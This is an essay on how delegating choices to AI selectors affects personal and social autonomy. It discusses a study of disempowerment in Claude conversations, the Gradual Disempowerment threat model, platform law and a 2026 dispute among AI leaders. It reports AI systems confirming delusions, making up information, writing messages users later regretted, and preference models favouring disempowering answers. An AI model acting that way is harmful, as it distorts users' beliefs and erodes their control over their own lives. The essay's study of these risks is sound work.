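Someone who has let a program choose her films for five years could test her approval of it by learning how it chooses, then spending a month without it. If she still wants it back, her approval rests on more than habit. The test is imperfect because the program has already changed her taste. A better test would be possible if she had written down at the start what she wanted, such as one film a month unlike anything she had seen before. She could then compare the program's choices with a standard it had no part in forming.

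### Signs of lost autonomy in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, and her actions do not fit her values.

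Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when those aren't really her priorities. Or it could draft a public comment for her that fails to express her view. Under this definition, deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill she doesn't need in order to see clearly and act on her values, such as navigating by the stars.

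Conversations rarely show what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. It also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What the AI might distort | What counted as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
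|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | the AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| value judgments | the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| actions | the user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depended on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

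These figures don't measure how often people lose autonomy. For values and actions, the ratings depend mainly on how much a user delegates, so someone who had carefully chosen to rely on an excellent adviser could get the same rating as someone who had stopped thinking. For beliefs, severe potential includes made-up information, which is poor performance by the AI. Anthropic's own summary is therefore too strong in saying that severe potential means a user's autonomous judgment is "fundamentally compromised".

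The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues say, because distortion was counted only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. People who regret a breakup six months later don't usually go back and tell the chatbot. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would have nothing to report, so finding no distorted value judgments is only weak evidence that there were none.

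The check on the ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The study's most useful evidence about endorsement comes from a separate set of conversations that users rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In the main sample, most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Conversations that showed distorted actions got a lower share of thumbs up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Users' approval at the time is therefore weak evidence of whether their autonomy has suffered, particularly when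 the AI has changed what they believe.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users leave ratings.

Training on such approval could make the problem worse, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. For each prompt, they had a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among up to 32 answers. Its choices were about as disempowering as the answers it chose from.

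### When delegation costs little autonomy

Taken together, the arguments suggest that a person loses little autonomy by delegating a judgment if:

- she knows what the program selects for and who benefits from its choices;
- she can undo its choices, stop using it and still choose without it;
- her approval of it rests partly on something the program did not supply;
- she wants the result more than the experience of choosing.

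A user doesn't need to understand the program's code to know its criteria, just as Hardwig's patient doesn't need to understand cardiology. But a user who doesn't know the criteria has little basis for trusting the program and may not notice when they differ from her own.

Kant helps explain why it matters that a person who delegates judgment can stop. He allowed a person to put off enlightening himself for a limited time, but not to renounce it altogether. He also thought that a church assembly could not bind its successors to a fixed set of doctrines, even by oath. A widow who lets her sister manage her money for six months has postponed some decisions. If she signs everything over for good, she can't reconsider later, however sensible the arrangement looked at first. If she relied on a program instead, stopping could be difficult even without a contract if she had lost the skill to manage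 her money herself.

These conditions come in degrees, and delegation that fails one is not necessarily wrong. For example, a patient may reasonably accept an irreversible operation on a surgeon's advice. The conditions apply only when a person chooses to delegate. If her employer requires her to follow a program's judgment, Kant would distinguish her duties at work from her freedom to argue in public. He thought an officer had to obey an order he considered mistaken, but should be free to publish his criticisms of it.

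### A film, a research problem and a job

A film recommendation meets most of these conditions easily. If the film is bad, the viewer has lost two hours. She still watches it and forms her own opinion, which Nguyen thinks is the most valuable part, though if she also enjoys browsing, she loses that. Martínez Marín's *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* distinguishes experiential, competence-based and personal autonomy. A recommendation leaves her free to experience the film for herself and to work out why it is good. But following recommendations for many years could affect her personal autonomy, which concerns whether she identifies with the things she finds valuable.

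She can guard against this by choosing every tenth film herself. If she likes 80% of the program's choices and 60% of her own, doing so would lower the share of films she likes only from 80% to 78%. She would also find out whether her taste had changed in ways the program's choices didn't reflect.

The choice of a research problem affects more people than the researcher. A doctoral student may spend four years and a lot of public money on it, and the people who might benefit care about the result, not how much she enjoyed choosing the problem. If a program is better than she is at identifying promising problems, she should weigh its advice heavily.

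She still needs direct autonomy over the reasons, because she will rely on them after choosing the problem. When an experiment fails in the second year, she has to decide whether to repair it or give up, and she can't do that well unless she understands why the problem seemed worth solving. She could ask the program again each time, but then she would be like Brandon in the museum, and she is supposed to be learning to do research. As a reasonable compromise, the program could suggest five problems with its reasons, and she could investigate them and choose one. If the five are about equally promising, she can pick the one she cares about most, and other people lose almost nothing.

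Leaving a job is the hardest of the three to delegate without loss. In the earlier example of 100 people wondering whether to quit, 70 were already leaning toward the right choice, and 90 chose well when they followed a good adviser. Anyone who says they should all decide for themselves has to explain why that is worth 20 worse decisions. It may be if a worse decision means six months in a job they dislike, but it probably isn't if it means losing their homes.

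The example assumes that there is a right answer for the adviser to find. Suppose a program predicts that an accountant would rate her life 8 out of 10 in five years if she stayed in her job, and 7 if she retrained as a nurse. Even if both predictions are accurate, she still has to decide which kind of person she wants to become, because her choice may change what she values. If she stays, she may come to care more about money and free weekends, and judge her life by those. But she may now think that looking after people matters more, and not want to become someone who has stopped thinking so.

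She could delegate the forecasts, such as how likely she is to find work and what it would pay, and decide for herself how much each outcome matters. If she also wants the program's verdict, she should first write down her own answer and her reasons. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to think again. If she then retrains and has a miserable first winter on the wards, she can reread her reasons and check whether they still hold.

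## Who controls the standards when machines select for a society

A viewer who dislikes a program's choice of films can stop using it, but she will still live with some of its effects. She can't stop other people from using it, and what they watch affects which films studios make.

Suppose 50,000 people regularly buy novels. When they browse for themselves, each has a 10% chance of buying a given unusual novel. When they follow a program's recommendations, which saves them half an hour per book, the chance is 1%. A publisher needs to sell 3,000 copies to cover its costs. If everyone browses, the novel sells about 5,000 copies. If everyone follows the program, it sells about 500, and publishers stop printing novels like it. If one reader then goes back to browsing, she loses half an hour per book and adds less than a tenth of a sale. About 28,000 readers, or 56%, would have to go back together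 for such a novel to cover its costs again. Each reader therefore has a good reason to follow the program, even if all 50,000 would gladly give up the half hour to keep unusual novels in print.

Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks it is a mistake to ask what "we" want from AI, because "There is no 'we' who 'decides' questions such as these." The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member, quotes the line from his newsletter. He is right that scattered readers don't decide together, but the company that runs the program does make decisions. If it designed the program to find the 5,000 people who would buy the novel, publishers could keep printing such books, but readers have no vote on that design.

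People whose work goes through an AI selector often can't opt out. A novelist who refuses to use AI still can't stop publishers from using it to sort submissions.

### Whether culture would still serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues take this worry much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, without any AI seizing power. The cultural part of the argument goes roughly like this:

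1. Culture has served people partly because it depended on them to invent ideas, repeat them and choose among them.
2. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them therefore tended to lose support.
3. Machines can increasingly produce, transmit and select ideas.
4. So ideas can spread with less help from people, and the pressure on culture to suit people weakens.

A diet that makes people ill eventually fades as its followers give it up and warn their friends. But if programs write the posts about it, and other programs rank those posts by how long people look at them, the diet can keep finding new followers after the old ones have quit. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of human control in one area to speed up losses in others. For example, people whose labor the economy no longer needs would have less money and political influence with which to protect their culture.

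The word "partly" in the first step matters because culture's dependence on people gave them some power over it but did not ensure that they used it well. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, although people did all the teaching and copying. Culture would still depend partly on people if machines did all the writing and ranking, because platforms earn money from human attention. But that would tie culture to whatever holds people's attention, which may not be good for them.

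In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for treating technology as the main force in history. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In them, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers' beliefs can ruin a financially sound bank. Expectations about AI could likewise change events before the technology itself does. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future is no safer, because the scenarios underestimate the chance of major social conflict.

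A defender of Kulveit could reply that opposition needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because platforms need viewers. If machines reduce those needs, people's success in resisting earlier technologies is less reassuring. For now, people have plenty of leverage. AI companies can't operate without data centers, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community.

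Ball objects that disempowerment has been slower than people who warn of it would have expected. In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson (2026) covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he argued that, if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is evidence against a fast decline but weaker evidence against a gradual one, and we can learn little from employment figures about who controls culture. Ball accepted that he could be wrong.

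### Markets, bureaucracies and large models

Societies let impersonal systems select long before they had computers. No one decides how many shoes a country makes or which trades die out. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts large models in this tradition, alongside print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy.

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to markets and governments because all three summarize information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price condenses many details about production into one number, so a buyer can respond to a shortage of tin without knowing what caused it. Similarly, a government's categories summarize a population, and a large model summarizes a body of text and images. Every summary leaves things out. Prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions. Before the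 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to instability in housing. Large models tend to be least accurate about what is rare in their training data, so Farrell and colleagues worry that they could make culture more uniform.

If this comparison is right, delegating selection to something impersonal can't by itself be the loss, because people have lived with markets and bureaucracies for centuries. They made those systems tolerable by building institutions around them, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside the industries had to work for these institutions and keep revising them.

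Farrell and colleagues also deny that large models are intelligent agents, and in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see them as agents in the making. This view was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now that AI agents can work alone for long periods and Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the comparison with bureaucracies still holds, since a government office is full of intelligent agents and societies still had to learn to control it.

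Machine selectors are harder to control than markets or bureaucracies for two reasons. First, a company owns its ranking program and can change the program's goal in an afternoon, whereas the price of wheat changes as millions of people buy and sell. Second, bureaucracies depend on officials who can object, leak or refuse, as the acting chair of the humanities agency did in trying to save some of the grants. A program that does the work of a thousand officials removes a thousand people who might have objected, which is Kulveit's point about participation on a smaller scale.

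### Who sets the criteria and who answers for them

Employees of a large platform set the criteria for selecting content, and users see only the results. In *Machine Manipulation*, a law review note, Alec Peters describes how Facebook ranks posts. The company feeds thousands of facts about the user and the post into hundreds of models, which predict things like how likely the user is to share the post. Another model combines the predictions into a score. Staff then add rules by hand, such as rules to keep a mix of post types. People at the company therefore choose what to predict, what the score should reward and which rules to add. Peters reports that AI recommendations account for more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube, so a few of these choices can affect a great deal of culture.

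An essay on algorithmic amplification from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that amplification algorithms push aside older social processes that gave people good reason to trust their results. Its example is a woman who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter and other people in her feed agreed. The official result comes from rules on who may vote, how officials count the votes and who announces the outcome, and people can examine and challenge each rule. A feed that ranks claims by predicted response has no comparable process. The essay argues that deleting false posts one at a time doesn't fix this, because the system keeps promoting new ones.

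Publishing a program's code would not help much. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram told a US Senate subcommittee in 2019 that no human could follow an explanation of how such a program works, as he recounts in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*. However, outsiders can test a program without understanding it. They could submit a thousand manuscripts to a publisher's program twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores. The program's owner can refuse them access, so a legal right to run such tests might be more useful than a right to read the code.

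Companies can easily shift responsibility for an AI tool's decisions to one another. Suppose a publisher buys a scoring program from a vendor, which built it on another company's LLM, and the program marks down novels by women. The publisher can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the LLM company, which can point out that the publisher chose the cutoff. The judge in the humanities case held responsible the officials who had chosen the tool and adopted its answers. Applied generally, that rule would give buyers a strong reason to demand evidence from vendors. It wouldn't help a novelist rejected because the program is a poor judge of fiction, since publishers don't owe writers a reason for rejecting them. Accountability matters most in institutions that owe people reasons for their decisions, such as courts and public funders.

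### Whether AI editing is protected speech

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech may limit how a government can regulate a selector. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. Supporters of the law argued that a few owners controlled the press and could manipulate public opinion, much as critics now say of platforms. The Court answered that choosing what to print was a matter of "editorial control and judgment". It later extended similar protection to a utility company's newsletter and the organizers of a parade.

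Peters argues that AI editing deserves less protection, for two reasons. The first is the listener's freedom, since platforms use behavioral data to manipulate what people do and want to a degree no human editor could. The second is that a platform that relies on machine learning may not be exercising any judgment of its own. It gives up control over its choices, because no programmer determines them in advance.

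The two reasons partly conflict. A platform that manipulates people to keep them watching retains some control, because it sets the goal and leaves the particular choices to the program. A newspaper editor who tells her staff to fill the front page with whatever sells does much the same, and the law would presumably still protect her front page.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform makes protected choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed. The Court did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI decide what counts as hateful. One possible test is whether people at the company chose a standard for what is worth showing and would defend it as their own. A magazine that trained a program on its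 editors' judgments would pass this test more easily than a platform that maximized viewing time.

Less protection for AI editing would give more power over it to legislatures and officials, not to users. Legislatures and officials may use that power to improve people's choices or to suppress views they dislike. The officials who canceled the humanities grants also applied a standard to other people's ideas, and the grantees won partly on First Amendment grounds.

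### The dispute of November 2026

That month, AI leaders argued in public about how much authority people should hand to machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that it was common inside Anthropic to favor giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which far surpasses human intelligence. According to Mills's sources, some employees thought people would do this and in many cases should. Supporters compare it with driving, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

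Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

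Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that he did not want to "surrender human free will" and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender'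 free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks.

The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. According to Castro, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same phrase for handing over governance. Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said he had mixed views on AI doing such tasks alone.

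His distinction is useful, but it leaves out most of the selection that machines now do. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but deciding which diseases get research money is closer to governing, and a program that ranks grant applications makes some of those decisions whenever a funder follows its ranking. The comparison with cars has a similar gap. Deaths per mile can show that a program drives better than people do, but not how many deaths a city should accept in return for faster traffic.

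Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Ball calls this expectation a "silent consensus", held because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and told his Harvard audience that he despised it. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from that lecture, he notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but added, "It's not my preferred outcome". One anonymous employee is weak evidence of what people at the labs believe. But if many of them think like him, they could help bring about a result that few of them would choose, much like the readers who follow the program.

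On November 30, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed restraints. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A company can drop a limit it has set for itself, and neither company's proposal gives outsiders a say in what AI selects for.

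### Competing selectors

Wolfram's proposal to the Senate would give users some say over the standards. A platform would keep its network and its content, but users could choose who ranked the content for them. He suggested two ways to do this. In the first, the platform describes each item with a list of numbers, and an outside "final ranking provider" uses these to rank the items. In the second, a "constraint provider" writes rules that the platform's own program has to follow, such as showing at least one item in ten from outside a user's usual interests. Newspapers, charities or new companies could become providers.

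This could solve the problem of the unusual novels. About 28,000 readers would still have to act, but they would only have to sign up with a provider that recommended such books as often as they would have bought them by browsing. Nobody would lose half an hour per book, so each reader would have much less reason to leave the effort to the others. Competition would also limit the damage from a single bad standard. Content that fooled one provider might not fool the rest, and a ban by one would not remove an author from the whole platform.

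Wolfram considered the objection that people would choose providers who told them what they wanted to hear. He replied that they would at least know they had chosen, as they do with a television channel. That helps with autonomy but does little for a society that needs its members to know some of the same facts.

Wolfram's design also leaves the platform with a lot of power. The platform produces the numbers that outside providers use, and if those numbers don't record whether a song is Australian, no provider can promote Australian music. Wolfram expected platforms to pay some providers a commission, which would make those providers dependent on the companies they were meant to check. Many users would probably keep the default ranking. And if most providers built their rankings on similar LLMs, their errors would be correlated, and having many brands would give users less choice than it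 appeared to.

### Reserving decisions for people

People can't choose a different selector when a government or an employer makes the decision, so some laws reserve a role for people. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid the law by having an employee sign whatever the score implies.

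A signature is worth little if the person signing has no time to think. Suppose a public funder's program rejects 24,000 applications a year. The cost of human involvement depends on what the rule requires:

| What people must do | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| confirm each rejection, at one minute each | 400 |
| read every rejected application, at half an hour each | 12,000 |
| read 480 appeals and 200 randomly chosen rejections, at half an hour each | 340 |

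The last rule takes less time than the first but still requires people to read applications. Appeals help applicants who suspect a mistake, and the random sample also covers those who never appeal. The readers would need the authority to overturn the program's decisions and enough practice to know when to do so. If they kept finding good applications among the sampled rejections, the funder would also have to reopen the rest.

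People could also reserve the choice of criteria for themselves, which takes far less time than reviewing individual cases. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI labs and national governments. Labs and governments would find it harder to control such an assembly, but it would need their cooperation to enforce its decisions. The decisions of a national assembly with a narrower task would be easier to enforce. For example, a country could choose a few hundred listeners by lottery, let them hear from musicians and platforms, and have them decide what share of recommended songs should be local. The legislature could make that share binding if the constitution allowed it, and a new panel could change the share after seeing what people had listened to.
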